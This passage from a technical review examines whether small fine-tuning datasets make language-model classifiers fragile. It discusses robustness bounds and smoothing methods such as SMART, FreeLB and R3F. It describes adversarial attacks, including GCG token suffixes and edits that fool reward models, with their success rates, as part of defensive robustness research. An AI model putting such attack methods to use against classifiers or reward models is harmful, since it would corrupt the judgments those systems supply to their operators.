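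Schmidt and colleagues mention prior information of this kind as a way around their bound, and pre-training might supply it. If a language model already represents "contrived" and "engineered" in nearly the same way wherever they mean the same thing, it doesn't have to learn to treat them alike from a small fine-tuning set.

Some theory suggests that this sort of knowledge does not require labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the expected error under attack into two parts. One is the ordinary classification error, which takes labelled examples to reduce. The other comes from predictions that change when an attacker perturbs the input. Unlabelled examples are enough to reduce this part, because checking whether a prediction changed does not require knowing the right answer. They found that with enough unlabelled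 data, learning to classify attacked inputs can be almost as easy as learning to classify clean ones. Their method also improved accuracy under attack on two image datasets.

Pre-training uses abundant unlabelled text, but not in this way. BERT learned to predict masked words and recognise consecutive sentences, and neither task penalises a representation that changes when a synonym replaces a word. Predicting the exact missing word may even reward a model for representing synonyms differently. We therefore can't assume that pre-training gives a model the knowledge it needs to be robust, but the number of fine-tuning examples alone does not determine how robust it will be.

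### More parameters permit a smoother fit

The other half of the complaint is about the number of parameters. A useful quantity here is a model's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that produced it. If the constant is low, the model is smooth, so a small change in the input can change the output only a little.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant. Consider models with p parameters, trained on n inputs of d dimensions whose labels contain some noise. Under conditions set out below, any such model f that fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

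Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/p).

The full bound also includes a factor for the amount of noise and how far the training error falls below it.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a space of many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family of models with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) functions that differ appreciably. For at least one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

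For a BERT-base classifier, p is 110 million. If each input has 128 tokens and each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, d is 128 × 768 = 98,304. With 1,000 examples,

√(nd/p) = √(1,000 × 98,304 / 110,000,000) ≈ 0.9.

With 100,000 examples, the minimum is about 9.5, roughly ten times the 0.9 for 1,000 examples. The absolute values mean little because the bound leaves out constants, but the minimum rises with the amount of data. Using BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters and represents each token by 1,024 numbers, would lower the minimum for 1,000 examples from 0.9 to about 0.6. The capacity argument would lead us to expect the reverse. A model with many parameters and few examples has the most room to fit its data smoothly, and the bound becomes restrictive only when the dataset is large relative to the model.

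Bubeck and Sellke describe one such smooth fit. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere nearly always lie at least a distance of 1 apart, so we can place a smooth bump on each training input that is as high as the label and shrinks to zero at a distance of 1. At each training input all the other bumps are zero, so the sum of the bumps fits every label exactly, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with the number of examples. Storing this function for n inputs of d dimensions takes n(d + 1) numbers. For 1,000 inputs of 98,304 dimensions, that is about 98 million numbers, slightly fewer than the number of parameters in BERT-base.

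The sum of bumps is useless as a classifier because its output is zero for nearly all new inputs, which usually lie as far from the training inputs as the training inputs lie from each other. A model can therefore be smooth and fit its training data perfectly without having learned anything about the task. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between training error, smoothness and accuracy under attack on new inputs as an open problem. Their law contradicts the idea that surplus parameters force a model to be rough, but it does not imply that training will produce a smooth fit or that a smooth fit will be a good classifier.

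A developer may be able to avoid roughness by stopping training early. The law covers only models that fit their training labels beyond the noise level, so its bound does not apply if training stops at that level. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped.

### Does text meet the assumptions?

The law rests on three main assumptions, and fine-tuning on text fits some of them better than others.

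Bubeck and Sellke's general theorem requires that a small change in the parameters change the model's output by a limited amount, and that the parameters not be enormous. A transformer with bounded weights and bounded inputs should meet both conditions. The theorem does not depend on a particular architecture, although the class of networks that Bubeck and Sellke work out in detail has no attention layers, which multiply activations by each other.

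The bound requires noisy labels, because if the labels followed perfectly from the text, a smooth model with no errors might exist even among models with few parameters. Sentiment labels are usually noisy, since reasonable readers disagree about lukewarm reviews. Fine-tuning on a small set often drives the training error close to zero, which is below the noise level.

The most doubtful assumption for text is isoperimetry. It requires that every smooth function of the inputs stay close to its average for nearly all of them. In symbols, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

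P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. Gaussian noise has this property, and so do points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions, for instance one for each topic. Embedded text looks rather different. Each position in a sentence can hold only one of a finite list of vectors, one per token in the vocabulary, and the choice depends strongly on the neighbouring words. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) pursues a version of the law without this condition. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it in other directions, including to uneven mixtures and to examples that depend on each other in sequence.

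Even if the law applies to text, 98,304 is probably too high for d. Bubeck and Sellke face the same problem with images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels but an estimated effective dimension only slightly above 10. They hope the law holds with the effective dimension in place of the literal one. If the effective dimension of 128-token texts were 1,000, the two figures for BERT-base would fall from 0.9 and 9.5 to about 0.1 and 1.0, and the number of parameters would be even less of an obstacle to a smooth fit.

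The 1,000-example figure can't be taken literally, because the formal theorem applies only to datasets of more than 20,000 examples, even in the most favourable case. The version in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* still requires more than 11,000. The calculation illustrates how the bound scales with data and parameters, but doesn't predict how any particular classifier will behave.

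### What fine-tuning does with its spare parameters

If smooth and rough fits both exist, the next thing to ask is how much of its freedom fine-tuning really needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this by restricting the freedom. If θ₀ is the vector of all pre-trained parameters, ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry separately. They instead trained a much shorter vector z and used a random projection P to spread it over the full set of parameters:

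θ = θ₀ + Pz.

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of z that gives nearly the same performance as full fine-tuning. On MRPC, where a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, a z with 200 entries brought RoBERTa to 90% of its full performance.

MRPC has a few thousand training pairs, so this restricted model had more examples than adjustable parameters. Larger models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension than smaller ones after the same number of pre-training updates. Aghajanyan and colleagues also derived bounds on generalization error that depend on the intrinsic dimension, not the total number of parameters. The task therefore requires fewer adjustable parameters than a ratio of 110,000 per example suggests, and a bigger model may need even fewer.

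This does not prove that full fine-tuning is safe. A solution with 200 adjustable numbers exists, but full fine-tuning may not find it or anything similar. The experiment measured performance only on clean inputs. A short z also doesn't guarantee a smooth model, because P spreads a change in a few numbers over the whole network, which could still make the output very sensitive to some inputs.

When BERT's larger version is fine-tuned on small datasets, some runs fail. Two studies found that much of this instability came from poor optimisation. People had taken it as another sign of excess capacity, because a huge model that had simply memorised a few thousand examples might be expected to fail in some runs.

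*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) examined failed runs and concluded that neither small datasets nor catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier learning through later training) adequately explains them. Part of the cause was vanishing gradients, which became so small early in training that the weights hardly moved. A model stuck in this way has not overfitted, since it has barely learned its training examples. But the study also found runs that reached almost the same performance on the training data and yet varied widely in accuracy on new examples. As the capacity argument predicts, training reached different fits to the same data, and some were better than others.

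*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) traced the instability to three common training practices. Developers used a non-standard optimiser that gave biased estimates of the gradient. They kept parts of the pre-trained network that were of limited use for the new task. They also fixed a small number of training steps in advance, which could be too few for a small dataset. Changing these practices removed the common instability. It also shrank the advantage of several methods that other researchers had proposed for fine-tuning on few examples, which suggests that those methods partly made up for a poor training procedure.

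Neither explanation of the failed runs involves an attack, so they aren't direct evidence about robustness. But they give more reason to suspect that some small-data models in robustness comparisons are undertrained rather than overfitted. If so, longer training would help.

### Larger models fine-tuned on the same data

A more direct test of the capacity argument is to fine-tune models of increasing size on the same dataset and attack them. If surplus parameters cause fragility, the attacks should succeed more often as the models grow. With Nookala and colleagues' ALBERT models, attacks succeeded less often as the models grew, but the largest had only 235 million parameters.

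Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered a far wider range. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained each classifier for three passes over 20,000 examples, so the number of parameters per example rose from 380 to 580,000 across the Pythia models.

Howe and colleagues' main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), appends ten tokens to the input. It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one and repeats. For each classifier, they reported the median attack success rate over at least three random seeds.

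The effect of model size varied by task. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, although the largest had about 1,500 times as many parameters per example. On a spam-detection task, the attack succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model than against the 124-million-parameter one. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on IMDB and on a task about harmful responses, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust unless they are trained to be.

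These results show that more parameters per example do not always make a model more fragile, though the spam result leaves open the possibility that they sometimes do. The comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity, because a larger model usually also has better features from pre-training, which could hide some harm done by its extra parameters. Howe and colleagues also used 20,000 examples, a fairly large fine-tuning set, and did not repeat the comparison with 500.

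They did find that large models can learn robustness from few examples. Each round of their adversarial training added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds, with a total of 1,000 attacked examples, cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, though each round took more computation. If having too many parameters were the main obstacle, the largest models should have needed the most examples.

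A comparison of reward models, which score a chat model's responses, shows no steady trend with size either. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers had trained them on 26 million pairs of better and worse responses. In three of the four attacks, the attacker edits the worse response until it scores higher than the better one. The first uses crude changes to characters and words, the second uses token swaps guided by the model's gradients, and the third uses swaps proposed by another language model. In the fourth, the attacker inserts an irrelevant sentence into the better response and succeeds if its score goes up. The last row of the table shows a model that Tamber and colleagues trained on far fewer pairs.

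| Reward model | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Model-proposed swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |
| Tamber and colleagues' own, 3 billion | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |

Among the Skywork models, the middle size resisted all three kinds of edit best. The largest was about as vulnerable as the smallest, and it was the most easily fooled by an inserted sentence. The success rates are high partly because the attacker had up to 512 steps, with 256 candidate texts at each. Crude edits also took the most steps against the middle model (3 billion parameters), an average of 347, compared with 215 against the largest (8 billion) and 198 against the smallest. With only one model of each size, chance differences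 between training runs could account for some of this pattern. All three models also had an enormous training set, so they test the effect of model size, not of scarce data.

The two 3-billion-parameter models allow a rough comparison of the effect of the amount of data. Both started from the same pre-trained chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Tamber and colleagues trained theirs on a public collection of 80,000 pairs and a second public dataset, together a tiny fraction of Skywork's 26 million pairs. Crude edits succeeded against their model 93.3% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the Skywork model, and it also did worse against the other three attacks. Both models have the same number of parameters, so that cannot explain the gap. The amount of data might, but the pairs also came from different sources and the two teams trained their models separately, so the gap could equally reflect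 data quality or the training procedure.

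## How does overfitting make a model sensitive to small input changes?

Overfitting makes a classifier easier to fool if it causes the model's output to change more steeply with the input without moving new inputs further from the point where the label flips. To tell whether this happens, we have to measure slopes and distances around individual inputs, since the parameter count is not enough.

### The worst direction and a random one

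A small change δ to the embedded input x raises the loss by approximately ⟨g, δ⟩, where g is the gradient of the loss at x. If an attacker can move the input a distance of at most ε, the most damaging change to first order is along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖.

Random noise of the same length as the attacker's perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the loss gradient g. The squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each has the same average, 1/d. The noise therefore typically changes the loss by only ε‖g‖/√d. For a 128-token text in BERT-base, that is about 1/314 of the attacker's effect, and half the time the noise lowers the loss.

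Replacing a word changes its embedding from e to e′ and the loss by roughly ⟨gᵢ, e′ − e⟩, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's embedding. An attacker limited to word substitution cannot move the embedding exactly along gᵢ, but can pick the synonym whose difference from the original is closest to that direction, and can repeat this for several words so that the effects add up. The approximation may be rough because synonyms' embeddings can be far apart. TextFooler avoids this problem by querying the model and measuring the change directly.

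### Slope and margin

A steep slope does not flip a label by itself. Let the margin m(x) be the score of the correct label, before softmax, minus the highest score of any other label. The model is right as long as m is positive. A shift of length ε can lower the margin by about ε‖∇m‖, so an attack succeeds if

m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖ < ε.

An input's margin divided by its slope is roughly the distance from that input to the nearest one with a different label. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which this distance is less than ε. A more confident answer, meaning one with a larger margin, can be easier to flip if its slope is also larger. For example, an input with a margin of 4 and a slope of 10 flips at a distance of 0.4, while one with a margin of 2 and a slope of 2 flips at a distance of 1.

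The averaging classifier in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem shows how overfitting affects this ratio. In that problem, the attacker can change every coordinate by a fixed amount, so the relevant slope is the sum of the absolute weights.

| Training examples | Slope | Margin on a new input | New input flips at | Training input flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,700 | 10,000 | 0.25 per coordinate | 6.4 per coordinate |
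| 25 | 11,700 | 10,000 | 0.86 | 1.7 |

The noise that the classifier copied from its one training example makes its output more sensitive to small changes in any input, but increases the margin only on that example. This is the simplest form of the mechanism by which training on a small dataset could make a model fragile.

A network can also become steep by fitting contradictory labels. Suppose two nearly identical lukewarm reviews have embeddings 0.5 apart, and one is labeled "positive" and the other "negative". If training gives each a margin of 4, the difference between the positive and negative scores must change by 8 over a distance of 0.5. The slope is then at least 16 somewhere between the reviews, and at least one of them lies within 0.25 of the boundary. But a small dataset contains fewer such close pairs than a large one from the same source, so fitting it requires less of this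 steepness. Bubeck and Sellke's bound is consistent with this. If scarce data makes a model steep, copied noise is a more likely cause than contradictory labels.

The gradient of the loss can understate this sensitivity. With two labels, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin between the correct label's score and the other's. Its gradient is −(1 − p)∇m, where p is the probability of the correct label. If further training only doubles every score, a margin of 4 becomes 8 and ∇m doubles, so the label flips at the same distance as before. But 1 − p falls from 0.018 to 0.0003, which shrinks the gradient of the loss by a factor of about 27. A model that has become nearly certain after training on a small dataset can therefore look smooth when only its loss is measured.

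### How SMART smooths a model

Jiang and colleagues attribute overfitting on scarce data to the model's complexity and to aggressive updating. Their method, SMART, counters the complexity with a smoothness penalty and the aggressive updating with a limit on how far each update may change the predictions.

The penalty enters training as an extra term. Instead of the ordinary loss L(θ) alone, SMART minimises L(θ) + λR(θ), where

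R(θ) = (1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θ)).

Here f gives the label probabilities, and the maximum runs over all shifted embeddings x̃ᵢ within ε of the original xᵢ in every coordinate. The function ℓ is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

ℓ(P, Q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) + Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ).

If a shift lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.94, the penalty ℓ is about 0.002. If it lowers the probability to 0.70, ℓ is about 0.52. The second change in probability is 25 times as large as the first, but its penalty is about 270 times as large, so training concentrates on the inputs whose output changes most. The ordinary loss is still needed because the penalty does not depend on the correct label, and a model that gave every input the same output would have a penalty of zero.

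The limit on updates is a proximal term, meaning a penalty for moving away from a reference point. At step t the method looks for parameters that minimise

L(θ) + λR(θ) + μ(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θₜ)).

The last term compares predictions, so parameters may move freely as long as the model's answers on the training texts stay close to its previous answers. In practice Jiang and colleagues replaced θₜ with a running average of past parameters. One training step goes as follows:

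1. Draw a batch and add tiny random noise to each embedded text. Without the noise the search could not start, because at the original embedding the divergence is zero and so is its gradient.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the shifted embedding, take one step uphill, and clip each coordinate to within 0.00001 of its original value.
3. Update the model's parameters to reduce the ordinary loss, the penalty at the shifted embedding, and the divergence from the averaged model's predictions.
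4. Move the averaged model slightly towards the new parameters, by 1% of the difference during the first tenth of training and by 0.1% afterwards.

With these settings, the averaged model retains much more of the starting parameters on small datasets than on large ones. RTE has about 2,500 training pairs, so six epochs in batches of 32 take about 470 updates, after which the starting parameters still make up about 41% of the average. MNLI has 393,000 pairs, so the same schedule takes about 74,000 updates, and the starting parameters make up effectively none of the average by the end. The proximal term therefore keeps the model close to its starting point mainly when data is scarce. Even then, it does so imperfectly, because the new output layer begins untrained and the starting predictions reflect little of what the model learned in pre-training.

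### What SMART improved

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with and without SMART, then removed one remedy at a time. The scores below are for unaltered text. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | Without smoothness penalty | Without proximal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
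| MRPC (F1 score) | 3,700 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |

SMART improved results by 7.7 points on RTE and 1.1 points on MNLI, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that it prevents overfitting on small datasets. Their error analysis on MNLI is consistent with this conclusion. With RoBERTa, SMART brought larger gains on examples whose five human annotators disagreed, which have the most label noise for a model to fit.

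However, the ablation gives little support to the idea that the small-data models did poorly because they lacked smoothness. Removing the smoothness penalty lowered the RTE score by 0.4 points, or about one of the 277 pairs in the development set, and removing the proximal term didn't lower it at all. Either remedy alone therefore produced nearly the whole gain. The penalty contributed most on MNLI, the task with the most data, where it accounted for 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained.

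Either remedy could replace the other on RTE, so both may have corrected the same problem, which may not have been overfitting. Zhang and colleagues traced much of BERT's instability on small datasets to poor training practices, and a method that steadies the updates might also reduce that instability. Scores on the training set would help distinguish overfitting from unstable training, but the comparison uses only development scores.

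Jiang and colleagues also trained on fractions of SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for the same three-way task as MNLI. They started from MT-DNN, a version of BERT already trained on several labelled tasks at once.

| SNLI training pairs | BERT | MT-DNN | MT-DNN with SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 549 | 52.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| 5,493 | 78.1% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| 54,936 | 86.7% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| 549,367 | 91.0% | 91.5% | 91.6% |

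With 549 pairs, earlier training on related tasks added nearly 30 points and SMART added 0.6. On SciTail, a set of science questions recast as sentence pairs, 23 training pairs gave 51.2% for BERT, 81.9% for MT-DNN and 82.3% for MT-DNN with SMART. The large gains at small sizes therefore come from other labelled data. The experiment doesn't show what SMART alone would have done with 549 pairs, because it didn't test BERT with SMART but without the extra tasks.

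ANLI is the closest the experiments come to adversarial inputs. It is a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote, in three rounds, to fool existing models. After training on ANLI alone, RoBERTa-large scored 51.9% on the test set with ordinary fine-tuning and 56.9% with SMART. When the training data also included three other collections, the scores were 53.7% and 57.1%, although SMART's accuracy on the first round was lower, at 72.4% compared with 73.8%. These figures measure generalisation to difficult inputs, though Jiang and colleagues present them as evidence of robustness to attack. The models trained on the same kind of hard example that they were tested on, and no attacker altered a text to exploit the finished model. The other experiments measure generalisation to ordinary inputs, so none of the results shows accuracy under attack.

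### Measuring smoothness after fine-tuning

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), from the same period, includes a direct measurement of smoothness. Its method also shifts the embeddings during training, but it chooses shifts that raise the loss on the correct label instead of the divergence between two predictions. It starts from a small random shift, repeatedly steps along g/‖g‖, the direction that raises the loss fastest to first order, and pulls the shift back whenever it leaves the permitted ball. It collects the parameter gradients at every step and applies them in a single update, so the model learns from several shifted copies of each text. On GLUE, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4. R3F, a later method, replaces such worst-case searches with random noise.

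To measure smoothness, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in three ways on the same small datasets. They ran a 2,000-step search around each development example for the shift that raised the loss most. They used only examples that all three models classified correctly, and chose a radius for each example within which a reference model made no errors. The table gives the median rise in loss, in units of 0.0001, when the FreeLB model was the reference. The task in CoLA, which has 8,500 training sentences, is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Standard adversarial training trains only on the final, worst shift.

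| Training method | RTE: rise in loss | RTE: score | CoLA: rise in loss | CoLA: score | MRPC: rise in loss | MRPC: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.1 | 86.7 | 6.1 | 69.9 | 102 | 91.7 |
| Standard adversarial training | 4.7 | 87.4 | 128.2 | 70.8 | 57 | 91.2 |
| FreeLB | 3.0 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 71.4 | 36 | 91.2 |

FreeLB gave the smoothest model on all three tasks. Zhu and colleagues associate smoothness with better generalisation, and the RTE results fit this. On CoLA, however, standard adversarial training made the loss about twenty times as sensitive as ordinary fine-tuning did, yet the model scored higher. On MRPC, both methods made the model smoother, but its score fell by half a point. Therefore, neither a higher score on unaltered text nor greater smoothness is good evidence of the other.

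The table compares slopes, not attack success, because the reference model's labels cannot, by design, flip inside the chosen radius. Most of the rises in loss are also tiny. A rise of 0.0005 is harmless when the model is confident, but a confident model's loss can understate how steeply its score changes with the input.

A model's output may change sharply in only a few input directions, which an average over many inputs could miss. Choi and Ko (2025), in *Robust fine-tuning for low-resource NLP*, found that models with little training data tend to overfit the most salient features of that data, especially features of its domain. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on a few hundred film reviews might rely on cinema vocabulary. Their method reduces the influence of domain information in the embedding space. It improved results on text from other distributions and kept performance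 on the original distribution about the same. If overfitting concentrates in such features, a penalty on sensitivity in all directions acts largely on directions that were never a problem, and an attacker would find the weakness faster by swapping domain words than by adding random noise. The improvements that Choi and Ko report are in generalisation, so this remains a conjecture about attacks.

### Flatness in the weights

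Another line of research measures overfitting by perturbing the weights instead of the input. The sharpness of a trained model is the rise in its training loss when its weights w move a short distance:

S(w) = max L(w + v) − L(w), over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ.

A model is flat, or has low sharpness, if small changes to its weights barely increase its loss. Many researchers expect flat models to generalise better, because a model that still works with slightly wrong weights should also work on slightly different data. If small input changes also had little effect on flat models' outputs, sharpness would connect overfitting to fragility.

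For a single linear score ⟨w, x⟩, if the loss on an example is flat under small relative changes to the weights, it is also flat under small relative changes to the input. Shifting the input by δ changes the score by ⟨w, δ⟩. Adding ⟨w, δ⟩x/‖x‖² to the weights changes the score by the same amount, and the length of this weight change is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. Moving the input by 1% of its length therefore has the same effect as some change to the weights of at most 1% of their length.

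The simple version of this argument fails for deeper networks. In a network that computes θ₂θ₁x, with the target θ₂θ₁ = 1 and a squared loss, the settings θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ = 10, θ₂ = 0.1 define the same function, so they are equally vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Yet the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, a common measure of sharpness, is about 50 times as large for the second setting (about 200 against 4, at x = 1). Adaptive sharpness corrects for this by measuring each perturbation relative to the size of the weight it changes.

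Even adaptive sharpness, the corrected measure, failed to predict generalisation in a large comparison. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 BERT models that differed only in the random seed used to fine-tune them on MNLI. The models did about equally well on MNLI, but their error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one part of HANS, a test built to expose superficial strategies for the same task. The rank correlation between adaptive sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1.

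Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, among image classifiers that started from CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images, the flatter ones did worse on unusual images. The flatter classifiers had been trained with higher learning rates, which change the pre-trained features more, and the original features work better on unusual images. In that experiment, flatness went along with damage to pre-trained features, which is a cause of fragility according to the small-data explanation.

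Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) reply in *Hide & Seek* that adaptive sharpness was the wrong measure for transformers. Attention multiplies two weight matrices together, so one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix, undo this in the second, and leave the network's function unchanged. Adaptive sharpness accounts for rescaling individual weights but not for this larger family of equivalent settings. When da Silva and colleagues corrected for the whole family, they found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation in both image and language models. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) addresses the same problem by considering sharpness together with the size of the parameters, since a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. Whether sharpness predicts generalisation is therefore still disputed, and resolving this would not settle whether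 flat models resist attacks.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, address attacks directly. For the last layer of a classifier, they derive the relative sharpness at one input as

κ = ‖w‖² · Σ ŷₖ(1 − ŷₖ) · ‖φ(x)‖²,

where w holds the last layer's weights, ŷₖ is the probability of label k, and φ(x) is the representation that enters the layer. They prove that, under certain conditions, low sharpness at an input guarantees a neighbourhood in which the loss changes little. The guarantee is local and says nothing about inputs further away.

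Flatness can mislead because the middle factor shrinks as the model becomes more confident, whether or not its favoured label is correct. With two labels, the factor is 0.18 if the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9, and 0.002 if it gives 0.999. In experiments on image classifiers, Walter and colleagues found that attacks tended to move images out of sharp regions into much flatter ones, where the model was confidently wrong. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that once a model classifies every training example correctly, its sharpness keeps falling towards zero as its scores grow, even for a linear model whose decisions no longer change. Long training on a small dataset could reduce sharpness in this way without making the model more robust.

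Flatness may still help in practice. Walter and colleagues cite experiments in which training for flatness made image models more robust, even without attacked inputs. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) describes a case in which overfitting plainly harms resistance to attack, called robust overfitting. As adversarially trained image classifiers continue training on the same images, their loss on attacked training images keeps falling, while their loss on attacked test images eventually rises. The dataset stays fixed, so its size cannot explain the rise. But these models learned robustness from attacked inputs and failed to carry it over to new images. A text classifier trained only on clean sentences has no such robustness to carry over, and may be sensitive to small input changes for reasons that have little to do with overfitting.

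## What does fine-tuning do to the features learned in pre-training?

Fine-tuning could also make a model fragile by damaging general features from pre-training that would have helped it cope with altered text. Experiments consistently show that fine-tuning changes these features, but their results differ on how much useful information the model loses. They give only indirect evidence on whether a small dataset makes the loss worse.

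### Collapse, forgetting and distance

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) defines representational collapse as "the degradation of generalizable representations of pre-trained models during the fine-tuning stage". A pre-trained model encodes many things about a sentence, such as its topic, grammar and tone. Fine-tuning on film reviews rewards only the information that predicts sentiment in that training set, so the rest may degrade.

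For BERT, catastrophic forgetting would mean getting worse at its earlier task, predicting masked words. Representational collapse means that the representations become less useful for many tasks, including ones the model has never trained on. A model can forget without its representations collapsing. For example, if fine-tuning only rotated all the representations, the old layer for predicting words would fail, but a new layer could learn to use the rotated vectors and do just as well.

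The distance between old and new representations does not measure collapse. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every representation h. Each one moves by the length of c, which may be large, but a linear classifier that used the score ⟨w, h⟩ + b gives the same answers if we change b to b − ⟨w, c⟩. Even a small movement can destroy information. If past-tense and present-tense sentences differ by 0.1 along one direction, moving each representation by 0.05 to the midpoint erases the difference.

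Mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one variable reveals about another, would avoid this problem, but it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues instead used probes, which are small classifiers trained on frozen representations to find out what information they still contain.

### Two probing experiments and R3F

In one experiment, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 with several methods, froze each resulting model, and trained a new linear layer on it for each of six other GLUE tasks. A linear layer can only weigh and add existing features, so its accuracy indicates how much useful information it can extract from the frozen model. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results on all six tasks. The best always came from R3F, their proposed method, or its variant R4F. Both beat SMART, which penalises the largest change in output near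 each training text.

The other experiment fine-tuned one model on four tasks in sequence (SST-2, QNLI, QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same, and RTE). Aghajanyan and colleagues probed the model on SST-2 after each task. The probe's results got worse along the sequence with ordinary fine-tuning, but varied much less with their own method, R4F. They also cycled through the four tasks three times, and R4F again retained more than ordinary fine-tuning.

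Ideally, R3F would limit how far each update shifts the distribution of representations. That distribution is not directly available, so R3F limits changes in the output instead, by minimising

L(θ) + λ ℓ(f(x), f(x + z)).

Here f gives the label probabilities, ℓ is the same symmetrised divergence as in SMART, and z is random noise with a scale of 0.00001, added to the embedded text. R4F also divides each weight matrix of the output layer by its largest singular value, so the layer cannot enlarge differences between representations. This is meant to make changes in the output follow changes in the representations more closely.

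R3F adds little compute because it does not search for the worst shift. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an ordinary training step is equivalent to three forward passes, an R3F step to four, and a SMART step to at least six.

The benefits on unaltered text varied. On CoLA, the best of ten RoBERTa-large runs scored 68.0 with the usual recipe, 69.4 with longer training and a corrected optimiser, and 71.2 with R3F. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected that staying close to the original representations would be especially important when a model trains on English and is then tested in other languages. On one such test in 15 languages, R4F raised the average score from 80.9% to 81.4%, so any collapse it prevented had lowered the score only slightly.

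All these experiments measure transfer to other tasks or performance on ordinary text. Aghajanyan and colleagues did not attack their models, so we cannot tell from their results whether representations that transfer better also resist word substitution. The R3F penalty encourages a smooth output without referring to the pre-trained model, so it can preserve old features only indirectly.

### REPINA and a second set of probes

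Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, compare the new representations with the old ones directly. Their method, REPINA, adds the penalty

min Σ ‖f_pre(x) − φ(f_fin(x))‖², with the minimum over all φ in a chosen class,

where f_pre(x) and f_fin(x) are the representations of x before and during fine-tuning. The function φ tries to reconstruct the old representation from the new one. In the strict version, φ may only leave its input unchanged, so every movement counts as damage. In the looser version, φ is a two-layer network, so the representations may shift, rotate or stretch as long as the network can undo the change.

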